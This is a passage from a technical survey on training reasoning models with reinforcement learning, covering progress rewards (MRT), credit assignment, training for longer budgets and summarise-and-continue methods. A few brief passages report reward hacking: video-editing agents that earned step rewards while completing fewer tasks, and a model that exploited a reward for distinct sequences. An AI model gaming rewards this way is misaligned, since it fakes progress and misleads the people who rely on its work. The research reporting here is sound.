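| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
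|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes an expert that behaves fairly similarly to the base model. DeepSeek-R1 was much stronger than Qwen2.5-32B, so its traces could contain solutions that Qwen2.5-32B would rarely or never produce. Yue and colleagues found the same advantage in a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which solved more problems than its base model with both few and many attempts. But distillation still needs a stronger model to copy, and DeepSeek-R1 itself learned through RL, so distillation passes on the results of reward-driven training.

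R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used both imitation and RL to build DeepSeek-R1. It first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand cleaned-up traces. This made the model's own traces readable, but it scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. RL then raised the score to 74.0%, and further rounds of imitation and RL brought it to 79.8%.

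Neither method works reliably on small models. In DeepSeek's early attempts, RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. As their responses grew longer, the models repeated themselves and could not make use of the extra length. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, so size is not the only reason. Liu and colleagues found that RL barely helped a Llama model with 3 billion parameters until it had trained on more mathematical text, which suggests that a small model needs enough subject knowledge before RL can help.

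Imitating long traces can also lower a small model's accuracy by making it loop more often, as the Jais 3 models did after imitation training. When DeepSeek tested the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.6, it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. With greedy decoding, however, the same model looped in most of the responses that Pipis and colleagues collected.

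## Rewarding progress during the reasoning

An outcome reward gives idle and useful steps the same credit, so Qu and colleagues, who also ran the forced-continuation tests with "Wait", proposed adding a second reward for progress during the reasoning. They published the method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), in March 2025. Before training, they examined whether an existing reasoning model makes steady progress.

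### Cutting a trace after each episode

They chose R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It wrote four traces of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 40 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics, and for each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The researchers then measured its progress in four steps:

1. They divided each trace into episodes, which are stretches of reasoning without a change of direction. A new episode began where a step opened with a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But let me double-check".
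2. They cut the trace after every fifth episode, or every third on AIME.
3. They added a message that time was up and that the model should answer from what it already had.
4. They collected eight answers from each cut and recorded how often a single answer was right and how often a majority vote was.

In traces with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose from one cut to the next. In traces with 41 to 45 episodes, it stayed flat and sometimes fell. On these harder problems, stopping much earlier and voting among several short answers often did better for the same computation. The long trace contained all the information needed for such a vote, but the model did not use it.

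Qu and colleagues blame training with outcome rewards. Their evidence is indirect, because the model they tested had learned by imitation and had not itself been trained with RL. Selection may also flatten the curve, since a model tends to write its longest traces when it is stuck. But selection does not explain why voting did better, since the votes started from the same unfinished traces.

### Cumulative regret

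To measure progress, the researchers use the chance of success if the model had to answer now. They estimate it from the share of forced answers that are right. Let s₁ be this chance after the first episode, s₂ after the second, and so on. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the chances for the best model that training could produce from the same starting point, given the same number of episodes. The cumulative regret over k episodes is

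regret = (b₁ − s₁) + (b₂ − s₂) + … + (b_k − s_k)

averaged over the traces the model might write. Each bracket is the shortfall after one episode. The total stays small if the model soon reaches a point where it would probably answer correctly, and it grows with every episode that brings the model no closer.

Nobody knows how well the best possible model would do, so the researchers set every b to 1 when they measured regret. Suppose the chance of success after four successive episodes is 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The regret is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.9. If the chances were 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the regret would be 1.1. Both traces end with a 90% chance of success, so an outcome reward gives them the same reward on average. But if a user stopped them after two episodes, the trace with lower regret would have a 90% chance of success and the other only 50%.

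### The progress bonus

Training cannot minimise regret directly when the best possible model is unknown. MRT instead rewards each episode for the change it makes:

progress of episode j = s_j − s_(j−1)

In the trace where the chances of a right answer are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the changes after the first episode are +0.3, 0 and +0.4. The third episode gets no bonus, though an outcome reward would credit it along with the others. An episode that makes a right answer less likely gets a negative bonus. The full reward is the outcome reward plus α times the progress, where the constant α sets the weight of the bonus.

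SCoRe, the method for training self-correction, also rewards improvement, but only between two complete answers. MRT can give a bonus to an episode that contains no answer, such as one that rules out a bad approach, as long as it makes the model's best guess more likely to be right.

The model also cannot earn more reward by adding episodes, because the changes always sum to the final chance of success minus the initial one, here 0.7. Some other rewards for individual steps don't prevent such padding. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes how a model can raise a sum of step scores by writing safe steps that contribute nothing. A method called PURE avoids this by using the worst remaining step to score a trace, instead of the sum.

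### What the bonus costs to compute

One of MRT's two versions extends STaR and trains the model by imitation. It collects 20 forced answers after each episode and finds the episode after which they are most often correct. It then trains the model on the trace up to that point, followed by a correct answer. A trace with ten episodes therefore needs 200 forced answers, although each is much shorter than a full trace.

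The RL version cuts a trace after a random number of episodes. The model then writes several continuations from that point, along with a separate set of immediate answers, and comparing the two shows what further reasoning added. The reward applies to the whole continuation, so an episode that adds nothing can still be rewarded if another episode in the same continuation helps. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the training signal much noisier than rewarding each episode separately would.

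The estimates are also rough. The RL version generated four answers at a time. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from four answers is typically off by 25 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates is typically off by 35 points, which is more than the +0.3 (30 points) in the example. With 20 answers per estimate, the typical error in the difference is still 16 points. Training can use these differences only because their errors partly cancel over many problems.

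### Gains over outcome rewards

The researchers used the RL version to train two models with 1.5 billion parameters: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 4,000 mathematics problems, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview on 919 old AIME problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent with a budget of 16,000 tokens, averaged over 20 attempts per problem. AMC 2023 is another American mathematics competition, and the last column also includes the Minerva test.

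| Model and further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, none | 42.8 | 36.7 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 54.5 |
| DeepScaleR, outcome reward | 44.5 | 39.3 | 81.5 | 84.9 | 55.0 |
| DeepScaleR, length penalty | 40.3 | 30.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| DeepScaleR, MRT | 47.2 | 39.7 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill, none | 28.7 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 80.1 | 44.9 |
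| R1-Distill, outcome reward | 29.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 | 80.3 | 46.0 |
| R1-Distill, MRT | 30.3 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 47.1 |

MRT raised DeepScaleR's average score by 1.4 points and R1-Distill's by 2.2, while the outcome reward alone raised them by 0.5 and 1.1. The paper's claim that MRT's gain is two to three times as large is based on these figures, which differ by about one point for each model. Both models had already learned from RL or from the traces of an RL-trained model, which left less to gain.

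A plain length penalty lowered DeepScaleR's average score by 3.7 points. Such a penalty applies equally to useful and useless tokens, so a model can get a higher reward by committing to an answer too early. MRT shortened the traces only slightly. During training on the AIME problems, they averaged around 5,000 tokens with either MRT or the outcome reward.

The token savings appear when the answer is chosen by a vote among several attempts. To reach the same accuracy, models trained with the outcome reward needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as models trained with MRT (about 1.5 times in the paper's summary). The original R1-Distill model needed about five times as many as the MRT models on AIME 2024 and four times as many on MATH-500. These totals cover every attempt in a vote, so much of the savings may come from needing fewer attempts rather than from shorter traces.

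### Where the evidence is thin

MRT uses more computation in training than outcome-reward RL, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the two using equal total computation. They expect MRT would still perform better, but some of its advantage could come from the additional sampling. They also left their 7-billion-parameter model out of the RL experiments because of the computation required.

All the experiments were in mathematics, where a model can make a reasonable guess at the answer halfway through. A half-written program would usually fail its tests, so its chance of success might stay near zero until the last episode. The bonus would then add little to the outcome reward.

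Exploration is harder to reward. Suppose the chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.3 in one episode and then to 0.9 in the next. In the first episode, the model gave up an approach that would sometimes have led to the right answer, which let it find a much better one. That episode gets a bonus of −0.2, even though the total bonus for the two episodes is +0.4. Rewarding progress over longer stretches would credit the exploration, but would also reward more idle text. The researchers leave open whether the model's immediate best guess is the right measure of progress.

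### Finding the step that went wrong

Later methods try to avoid sampling many answers from every point in a trace. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three of MRT's developers, uses the written solutions that accompany many mathematics problems. The model compares its failed trace with the solution, finds the first mistake and writes a single corrected step. It is then trained to imitate the trace up to the mistake, followed by the corrected step, before ordinary RL begins.

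They tested the corrections on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When the model continued from its mistake, it was right 0.07% of the time and solved 29 of the problems at least once. When it continued from the corrected step, it was right 1.56% of the time and solved 80. Success was still rare, but RL had correct answers to reward on more problems. Without the written solution to compare against, the model's corrections raised the rate to only 0.17%.

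After RL, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14% higher than the original model's. The test used only 40 problems, chosen because their answers were easy to check.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each part of a trace without generating any extra text. It calculates how likely the model is to produce the known answer and the known solution after each part, and bases the credit on the change. This takes little compute because the model only has to read existing text. But the estimate can be badly wrong when a problem has several very different solutions, since the model may be making progress towards one that is not in the data.

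A model can also look for its first mistake without being given a written solution. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model writes four new continuations starting just before the step it picks as its first mistake. Training on these continuations applies only to the tokens after the restart. With roughly equal computation, the method did best on seven of ten tests with a 14-billion-parameter model and on six with a 7-billion-parameter one. On programming problems, the smaller model learned two to three times as fast with this method as with GRPO.

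Restarting at random steps did no better than GRPO, so the gain depends on finding the mistake. In programming, about half of the restarts came too late, after the first mistake, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of the four continuations succeeded for 16% of these late restarts, compared with 29% of those that came early enough. The larger model did not improve on olympiad problems, the kind used in training, scoring 26.0% before training and 25.5% after.

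### Partial credit on problems a model never solves

Partial credit should be most useful on problems that a model never solves, where an outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest result in favour of partial credit. They divide a written solution into a series of results, such as proved lemmas, that ends with the final answer. During training, each part of the model's reasoning trace earns credit for the new results it reaches.

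Counting results alone can give a failed trace a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose the written solution has five results, including the answer. A trace that reaches the first four but not the answer would earn 4 points, while one that takes a shortcut to the answer, reaching only one of the other four, would earn 2. Fu and colleagues therefore give credit for skipped earlier results that a trace no longer needs, so the right answer earns all five points however the model reached it. They prove that, if a model can learn to solve the problem every time, the best strategy under this reward is also the best under an outcome reward.

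The advantage grows quickly with the length of the task. In the earlier example, a model solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. Suppose each step reaches one intermediate result. Under an outcome reward, the theorem says that the strength of the training signal relative to its noise scales with the square root of the chance of success, which is about 0.001. If the reward is instead the share of intermediate results reached, the ratio scales as 1/√20, or about 0.22. Both figures leave out constant factors.

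On extremely hard mathematics problems, outcome rewards led to no improvement. Rewarding intermediate results raised both the success rate and pass@k when the models had larger token budgets. But this method needs a written solution for every training problem, so it cannot by itself teach a model to solve problems that nobody has solved.

### When rewards for steps do not help

Rewarding steps can also distract a model from finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos. An outcome reward alone raised their overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a fixed-weight reward for intermediate steps gave lower scores than the outcome reward alone on three of the four task types. The paper links this to reward hacking, in which the agents learned to earn the step reward while completing fewer tasks. Gradually reducing the step reward's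 weight during training gave the best score, 0.447. These results suggest that step rewards can help early in training but become harmful if they keep competing with the outcome reward.

Small gains may also be due to chance. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about videos. Rewarding the reasoning steps appeared to improve how well the models identified the relevant evidence by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two runs without these rewards differed by 0.015 because of random starting conditions alone. The strongest weighting of individual steps produced the lowest accuracy of the RL methods tested. With only two or three runs per method, the experiment could still have missed a small benefit.

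The same caution applies to MRT's one-point lead, because 20 attempts per problem reduce noise in testing but not differences between training runs. Zhang examined 42 papers on assigning credit within a trace or an agent's run. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training.

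According to Zhang, no paper had systematically tested by July 2026 whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for assigning finer credit within each attempt or for making more attempts with a single reward each. Zhang expects more attempts to work better for short reasoning problems and finer credit to be worth the extra computation for agents. An agent may take a hundred actions before it receives any reward, and a single reward gives very little information about which actions mattered.

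## Training for budgets longer than those seen in training

Rewards for right answers or for progress apply only to what a model writes during training, and developers limit the length of that text. A user with a harder problem may want to give the model several times its training budget. Researchers call it extrapolation when the model keeps improving with the larger budget. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary RL hinders extrapolation.

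### One limit, two failures

An attempt that reaches the training token limit without an answer earns no reward. Suppose that on a hard problem, a model can guess after 3,000 tokens and be right 10% of the time, or work for 12,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time. Training with a limit of 16,000 tokens favours the longer work, but training with a limit of 8,000 favours the guess, because the longer work is always cut off before it reaches an answer. The model learns to finish within the training limit, and it continues to do so when a user later allows more tokens.

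If the model does continue past the limit, its trace becomes longer than any it wrote in training, and the text often becomes repetitive. The same training can therefore cause both early stopping and looping.

The evidence for early stopping is fairly direct. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 can read 262,144 tokens, but it finished 99% of its answers to problems from HMMT, a school mathematics competition, within 16,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues infer that its developers trained it with about that limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they set the training limit themselves, at 4,000 tokens, and the trained model then used a 64,000-token budget much less effectively than the original model did.

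Setlur and colleagues, who introduced the p^k model, also tested whether ten open reasoning models could extrapolate to longer budgets. On AIME 2025, the models' accuracy improved little between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Those trained with RL did not extrapolate much better than a small model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. The researchers measured accuracy at shorter budgets by cutting off long responses, so the small gain partly reflects responses that had already ended.

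Raising the training limit is only a partial solution, because some problems will need more tokens than any limit allows. Longer traces are also harder to train on. Training compute grows roughly with the square of the trace length once traces are long, and a single reward has to cover more tokens, which makes the training signal noisier. Wu and colleagues could not reliably train their model with more than 32,000 tokens.

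### When checking is easier than solving

The e3 recipe, which Setlur and colleagues published in June 2025, tries to teach a model to make an attempt, check it and try again, a habit that should stay useful beyond the training budget. This works only if the model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, so the researchers compared a task where this is true with one where it is not.

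In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding an equation that works can take a long search, though checking one takes only a little arithmetic. In one published trace, the numbers are 14, 37, 56, 61 and 65, and the target is 466. The model found the solution, 37 × 14 − 56 + 65 − 61, in the last of 24 numbered steps. By then it had added up all five numbers seven times, getting 233 each time. The search was wasteful, but the model continued because it could check that each attempt had failed.

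The other task was to multiply two five-digit numbers without a calculator. The main way to check a product is to work it out again, so checking is about as hard as solving.

The researchers applied RL to 3-billion-parameter models. On Countdown, accuracy and response length both grew as they raised the training limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained with 512 or 1,024 tokens kept improving with test budgets 8 to 16 times as large. On multiplication, training limits above 2,048 tokens brought no further gain, and 16 times as much compute at test time added at most 2 points.

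In another experiment, the model imitated multiplication traces that checked each intermediate result. RL then made its responses longer, and the model extrapolated to budgets longer than those seen in training. The gap therefore depends on what a model has learned to check as well as on the task. But the traces came from stronger models, so imitating them may also have made the model better at multiplication.

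### What penalties for failed attempts do

GRPO makes every token in a failed attempt less likely, including the marker that ends the response. The probability taken from that marker goes to other tokens. Suppose that after a wrong answer, a model ends its response 80% of the time, writes "Wait" 15% of the time and writes something else 5% of the time. If training lowers the chance of ending to 60% and the others grow in proportion, the chance of "Wait" doubles to 30%. Some of the longer traces then reach the right answer and are rewarded, which makes the model check its answers even more often. Training a model to imitate successful traces doesn't have this effect, because it only teaches the model to stop where those traces stop.

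To test this, Setlur and colleagues removed the penalty and kept the reward for successful attempts. On Countdown, traces stopped growing in length and in number of attempts, and accuracy was lower. The model's choice of tokens also became less varied, and on mathematics problems more of its responses ended in endless repetition. On hard mathematics problems, the model trained with the penalty did better, and doubling the test budget widened the gap. On multiplication without the added checks, the penalty made little difference.

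GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers cannot explain these results, because the experiments used a version that gives every token equal weight.

However, longer traces do not always contain more ideas. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO and a related algorithm, and counted the distinct short sequences of tokens in each response. As responses grew longer, a smaller share of the sequences was new, so part of the extra length was repetition. With GRPO, length and accuracy also levelled off together.

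Their remedy reduces the reward for a failed attempt if it is shorter than a target, set at the original model's response length plus a fixed amount. Since a model could reach the target by padding, they add a second penalty for repeating the same sequences too often. Rewarding the number of distinct sequences directly had failed because the model learned to exploit that reward. With both penalties, accuracy rose by an average of 4.4% on tests similar to the training problems and 2.7% on others.

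### Raising difficulty and budget together

Penalizing failure lengthens traces only if the training limit leaves room for longer traces to succeed. Setlur and colleagues trained a model on easy mathematics problems in three separate runs, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained with 4,000 did best of the three when tested with 4,000, but it gained nothing when the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000, and it often stopped early with a wrong answer. The model trained with 16,000 learned less well because its training signal was noisier. Even when tested with 16,000 tokens, it did worse than the model trained with 8,000.

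The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When the researchers added hard problems at the 8,000-token limit, responses became shorter because many long attempts reached the limit before finishing and counted as failures. The model trained on a mixture of difficulties scored 58.9% on a similar mixture at 8,000 tokens, compared with 54.3% for the model trained only on easy problems. But the model trained on easy problems did better on AIME 2025 with 32,000 tokens, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones.

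Training on easy problems with a generous token limit can lead to a form of underthinking. On Countdown, a model that started with three-number puzzles and plenty of tokens learned to try many short combinations. When it moved on to six-number puzzles, it often abandoned an attempt before using all the numbers.

The e3 recipe therefore raises problem difficulty and token budget together, much as the web agents' training lengthened their horizon in stages. For each stage, the researchers choose the smallest reasonable budget at which doubling the tokens would multiply the current model's accuracy by no more than 1.2. If a model scores 30% with 4,000 tokens, 40% with 8,000 and 46% with 16,000, the first doubling multiplies accuracy by 1.33 and the second by 1.15, so they would choose 8,000. In the main experiment, they trained the model first on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium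 and hard ones at 16,000.

### Results for a small model

Setlur and colleagues applied the full recipe to Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2025, pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 22.2 | 39.5 | 54.9 |
| After e3 | 43.8 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 24.7 | 44.1 | 56.1 |

After the first stage, raising the test budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens improved accuracy by more than 10%. After the second stage, which had a limit of 16,000 tokens, accuracy kept rising up to a test budget of 32,000. The model also gained more from the larger budget when it continued on its own than when the researchers added "Wait" two to eight times.

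This is extrapolation, but only to twice the training budget. According to Wu and colleagues, models trained with such methods generally stop improving at three to four times their training budget. Setlur and colleagues say the main obstacle to longer traces was the original model's tendency to repeat earlier passages.

They also present the pass@32 results as evidence that RL can find new solutions, though whether it adds abilities is disputed. The evidence is weak because the gain on AIME shrinks from 8.3 points with one attempt to 2.0 points with 32, and 2.0 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The results do show that RL can improve single-attempt accuracy by 8.3 points without lowering pass@32.

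### Summarise, discard and continue

Reasoning Cache avoids very long traces by dividing the work into rounds:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a reasoning trace of up to 16,000 tokens, usually ending in an answer.
2. The same model, with a different instruction, summarises what it tried and concluded in up to 2,048 tokens. From the second round on, it also reads the previous summary and replaces it with an updated one.
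3. The program discards the trace.
4. The model reads the problem and the summary, then writes a new trace. It may check the earlier answer, refine the same approach or try another.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and takes the answer from the last trace.

Twelve rounds allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but each trace stays within the length seen in training. If the model stops early in one round, it starts another. The method takes less computation than a single long trace, because the model compares each new token with all the text before it. For very long traces, dividing the work into T rounds reduces the number of these comparisons by a factor of about T.

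Wu and colleagues first tested the procedure on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without any training. They used 30 problems from the November 2025 HMMT, which took place after the model's release. Accuracy rose from 39.8% with a single trace to 56.7% after twelve rounds. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 12 percentage points.

The summaries contributed to this gain. When the smaller model read its whole previous trace in each round instead of a summary, it scored 50.0% if told to improve the solution and 46.7% if told to verify and correct it. Repeatedly adding "Wait, let me continue thinking" also gave 46.7%. With that method, the answer rarely changed after the first few rounds, and later text was often repetitive.

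The summary also needs enough detail. Passing on only the answer gave poor results, and summaries of two or more paragraphs did best. Cutting each trace to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 tokens, nearly half the traces ended before reaching an answer and accuracy fell. The summaries of these unfinished traces recorded so little progress that the model tended to start again.

### Training on stored summaries

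The researchers then trained the model to make better use of summaries. For each problem, the program ran three rounds and picked two of the resulting summaries. The model wrote eight new traces from each summary, and GRPO training rewarded those with the right answer. Each trace had room to finish, so the researchers could reward each round separately instead of the whole chain at once.

In a second stage, the program stored summaries and used them as starting points, so the model could practise on summaries from later rounds without generating the whole chain again. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 at 192,000 tokens by 9.4 points over the first stage alone. A second stage without stored summaries added only about 4 points.

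The trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT with about 500,000 tokens, compared with the original model's 40% on a single trace of up to 16,000. The training budget of 16,000 tokens given in the paper is the limit for one trace. The first stage of training allowed three rounds, or up to 48,000 tokens, and the stored summaries extended the chains by three more rounds with each pass through the data. A budget of 512,000 tokens amounts to 32 rounds, so the model extrapolated to many more rounds than the first stage allowed, but by a smaller factor than comparing 512,000 with 16,000 suggests.

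### How much comes from the training

The table shows the effects of the procedure and of training separately. Ordinary RL used the same problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Reasoning in rounds used up to 192,000 tokens on the first two tests and 256,000 on the others. FrontierScience is a set of science problems written by experts, but the training used only mathematics. Accuracy is in per cent.

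| Training | How the model answers | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One trace | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| None | In rounds | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary RL | One trace | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary RL | In rounds | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| RL on summaries | In rounds | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

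The full method gained 26.5 points on HMMT. The procedure produced 16.9 of those points without any training, ordinary RL added 3.5, and training on summaries added another 6.1, or about two problems. On IMO-AnswerBench, the procedure alone produced only 5.4 of the 17.1 points gained.

Training on summaries beat ordinary RL on all four tests, but by only 0.6 points on FrontierScience. Ordinary RL had lowered the single-trace score on that test, yet the resulting model did almost as well in rounds as the one trained on summaries. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar science problems therefore did not depend on practising with summaries.

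A model trained for long traces was still competitive. With 81,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 81.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.5% on HMMT. Wu and colleagues consider AIME the test most likely to overlap with training data.

To test whether the method solves harder problems, the researchers chose olympiad problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. With 16 runs per problem and 256,000 tokens per run, the original model solved 20% of these problems at least once, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

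The 20% does not by itself show that rounds succeed where separate attempts fail, even though sixteen runs of 16 rounds also contain 256 traces, because the problems were selected for the failure of separate attempts. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time, and another 256 attempts would solve that problem more often than not. A fresh set of separate attempts would therefore probably have solved some of these problems too. IMO-AnswerBench provides a fairer comparison, since one run of 256,000 tokens did much better there than a majority vote among 16 separate traces with the same total budget.

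### What a summary loses

A summary can preserve a wrong conclusion after the program has discarded the work behind it. In one worked example from Wu and colleagues, the model must find the side length of a square with one side along a segment of length 1. The summary gives √2, which is impossible because the side cannot be longer than the segment. The correct length is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The summary also gives the wrong position for one corner. In the next round, the model recalculated that position, made a sign error and got the same wrong result. The example does not show whether the summary caused the model to repeat the mistake.

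Search problems are also difficult because a model that has to try hundreds of combinations needs a record of which ones it has already ruled out, and a short summary cannot list them all. Wu and colleagues expect the method to work best when a long stretch of reasoning leads to a few results that the model can state briefly. They also found smaller gains with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which sometimes ignored the summaries it read and left important details out of those it wrote.

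Shortening the text has benefits but loses information. Cao and Xie (2026) tested this tradeoff in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solve 64 unrelated multiplications in order. In most versions of the test, a program cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and let the model keep at most 256 tokens from it.

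| What the model keeps | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The whole trace | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| The last 128 tokens and an ordinary summary | 72.9% |
| The last 128 tokens and a summary from a trained model | 82.2% |
| The last 128 tokens and an exact record of progress | 87.5% |

With the whole trace in context, accuracy fell below 5% on the last problems, though they were no harder than the first. Unanswered problems counted as wrong, so the drop may reflect early stopping as well as mistakes. Either way, the length of the model's own earlier text lowered accuracy, which supports Wu and colleagues' reason for discarding it.

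On this task, copying the last few lines worked as well as an ordinary summary. But on HMMT, Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of a method that carries over only the end of the trace levelled off near that of a single trace. One likely reason is that the model needs to remember little except its place in a list of separate multiplications, while a competition problem may depend on a result from much earlier.

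### Learning to write better summaries

Wu and colleagues trained the model only to use summaries, not to write them. When they rewarded a summary according to how often the next trace was right, the resulting model was no better than the original. They attribute this to the reward, which is zero even for an excellent summary if the problem is too hard to solve in the next round.

Cao and Xie score summaries of a model's reasoning with a reward that does not depend on solving the problem. They record how the reasoning model continues from a full trace of 4,096 tokens, then measure how likely it is to write the same continuations after reading only a candidate summary and the last few lines of the trace. The summary earns more reward the less these probabilities fall compared with the full trace. Because a copy of the end of the trace would predict the next few words well, the reward gives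 extra weight to the tokens that such a copy predicts poorly.

The training changes only a separate summarising model and needs no correct answers. With 32,000 tokens for the reasoning model, the method beat both a single trace (by up to 7.7 points) and an untrained summariser (by up to 12 points) in all nine settings tested. Its lead over a single trace grew with the budget, reaching 10 points on three years of AIME problems at 128,000 tokens.

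Another approach rewards every reasoning trace and summary in a chain if the final answer is right, so an early summary can earn a reward for helping a much later round. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *InftyThink+*, where a model first learned to imitate traces divided into rounds, then decided for itself when to summarise. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 21 points on AIME 2024, 9 more than with ordinary RL.

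This reward also favours finishing in fewer rounds. A right answer after n rounds receives a reward of 1 − ((n − 1)/φ)², where φ is the maximum number of rounds in training. If φ is 5, the reward is 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. The reward helped make the model faster, but it also reintroduces a training limit and an incentive to stop before reaching it, now counted in rounds instead of tokens.

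*ReSum* (2026) teaches a model when summarising helps by comparing how it continues from the same point in a trace with and without a summary.

### Proofs without a final answer to check

The RL in e3 and Reasoning Cache depends on answers that a program can check. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes the developers of Reasoning Cache, extended that method to mathematical proofs. For each problem, a large model wrote a marking scheme with points for intermediate results and deductions for common errors. A smaller model then used the scheme to grade each proof from 0 to 7 during training.

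Before RL, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate proofs from a much larger one. The training texts had at most 45,000 tokens, but afterwards the model often wrote hundreds of thousands, repeating itself or rambling until it reached its length limit. Imitation can therefore also produce a model that fails to stop when it should. RL shortened the responses, but early on about 60% of attempts still exceeded the limit, which weakened the training signal.

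On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad proofs, a model trained with ordinary RL and one trained with summaries did about equally well in a single trace. The model trained with summaries did better when both worked in rounds. Its lead was largest within the first three rounds, the number used in training. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had found a lead over the original model that kept growing with the budget. The benefit of this training may therefore extend less far for proofs than for problems with short answers.

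The final model's gain from working in rounds was also modest. The table compares it with a method that repeatedly combines several parallel attempts.

| Method | Average grade on IMO-ProofBench | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 40.0% | 93,690 |
| Three rounds with summaries | 44.0% | 237,379 |
| Combining parallel attempts | 56.9% | 2,045,764 |

The last method used almost nine times as many tokens as the three rounds, so the table does not show which works better at the same budget. A human evaluator who read a sample of the proofs agreed with the automatic grades on most problems and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit the grader.

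### Whether the model still needs the procedure

If a procedure outside the model produces much of the gain, training might eventually build that procedure into the model. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this with a procedure that calls a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times per problem and combines its solutions in a tree. The procedure solved 43.6% of a set of competition problems. The researchers then trained the same model to reproduce the whole process in one response, and its accuracy levelled off at about 36%.

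Their explanation is that many easy steps can add up to a computation that the model cannot do in one go. Checking whether a single link connects two points in a network is easy, but finding whether any path joins two distant points may take a long series of such checks. A program can keep track of the search between calls to the model. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, the researchers prove that a model with a fixed number of layers and only a short written trace cannot solve this path problem for every network.

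A model trained on a procedure's transcripts can match or outperform the procedure if the model is larger or writes a longer trace. When Gai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same transcripts, it matched the smaller model using the procedure. In a separate arithmetic test, a small model outperformed its own procedure after learning to write more steps. These students learned by imitation, and the main procedure combined parallel attempts, so the results do not show what RL could achieve with Reasoning Cache.

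These results suggest that the benefit of an outside procedure depends on the size of the model. The models that learned to reason for longer in e3, Reasoning Cache, *InftyThink+* and *QED-Nano* had at most 4 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model improved when it worked in rounds without being trained to do so, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether training would increase that gain.

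## Choosing how much thinking each task gets

A model that can use a large computation budget well doesn't need one for every task, so someone has to decide how much computation each task gets and what form it takes. An influential study of this choice appeared in August 2024, a month before o1.

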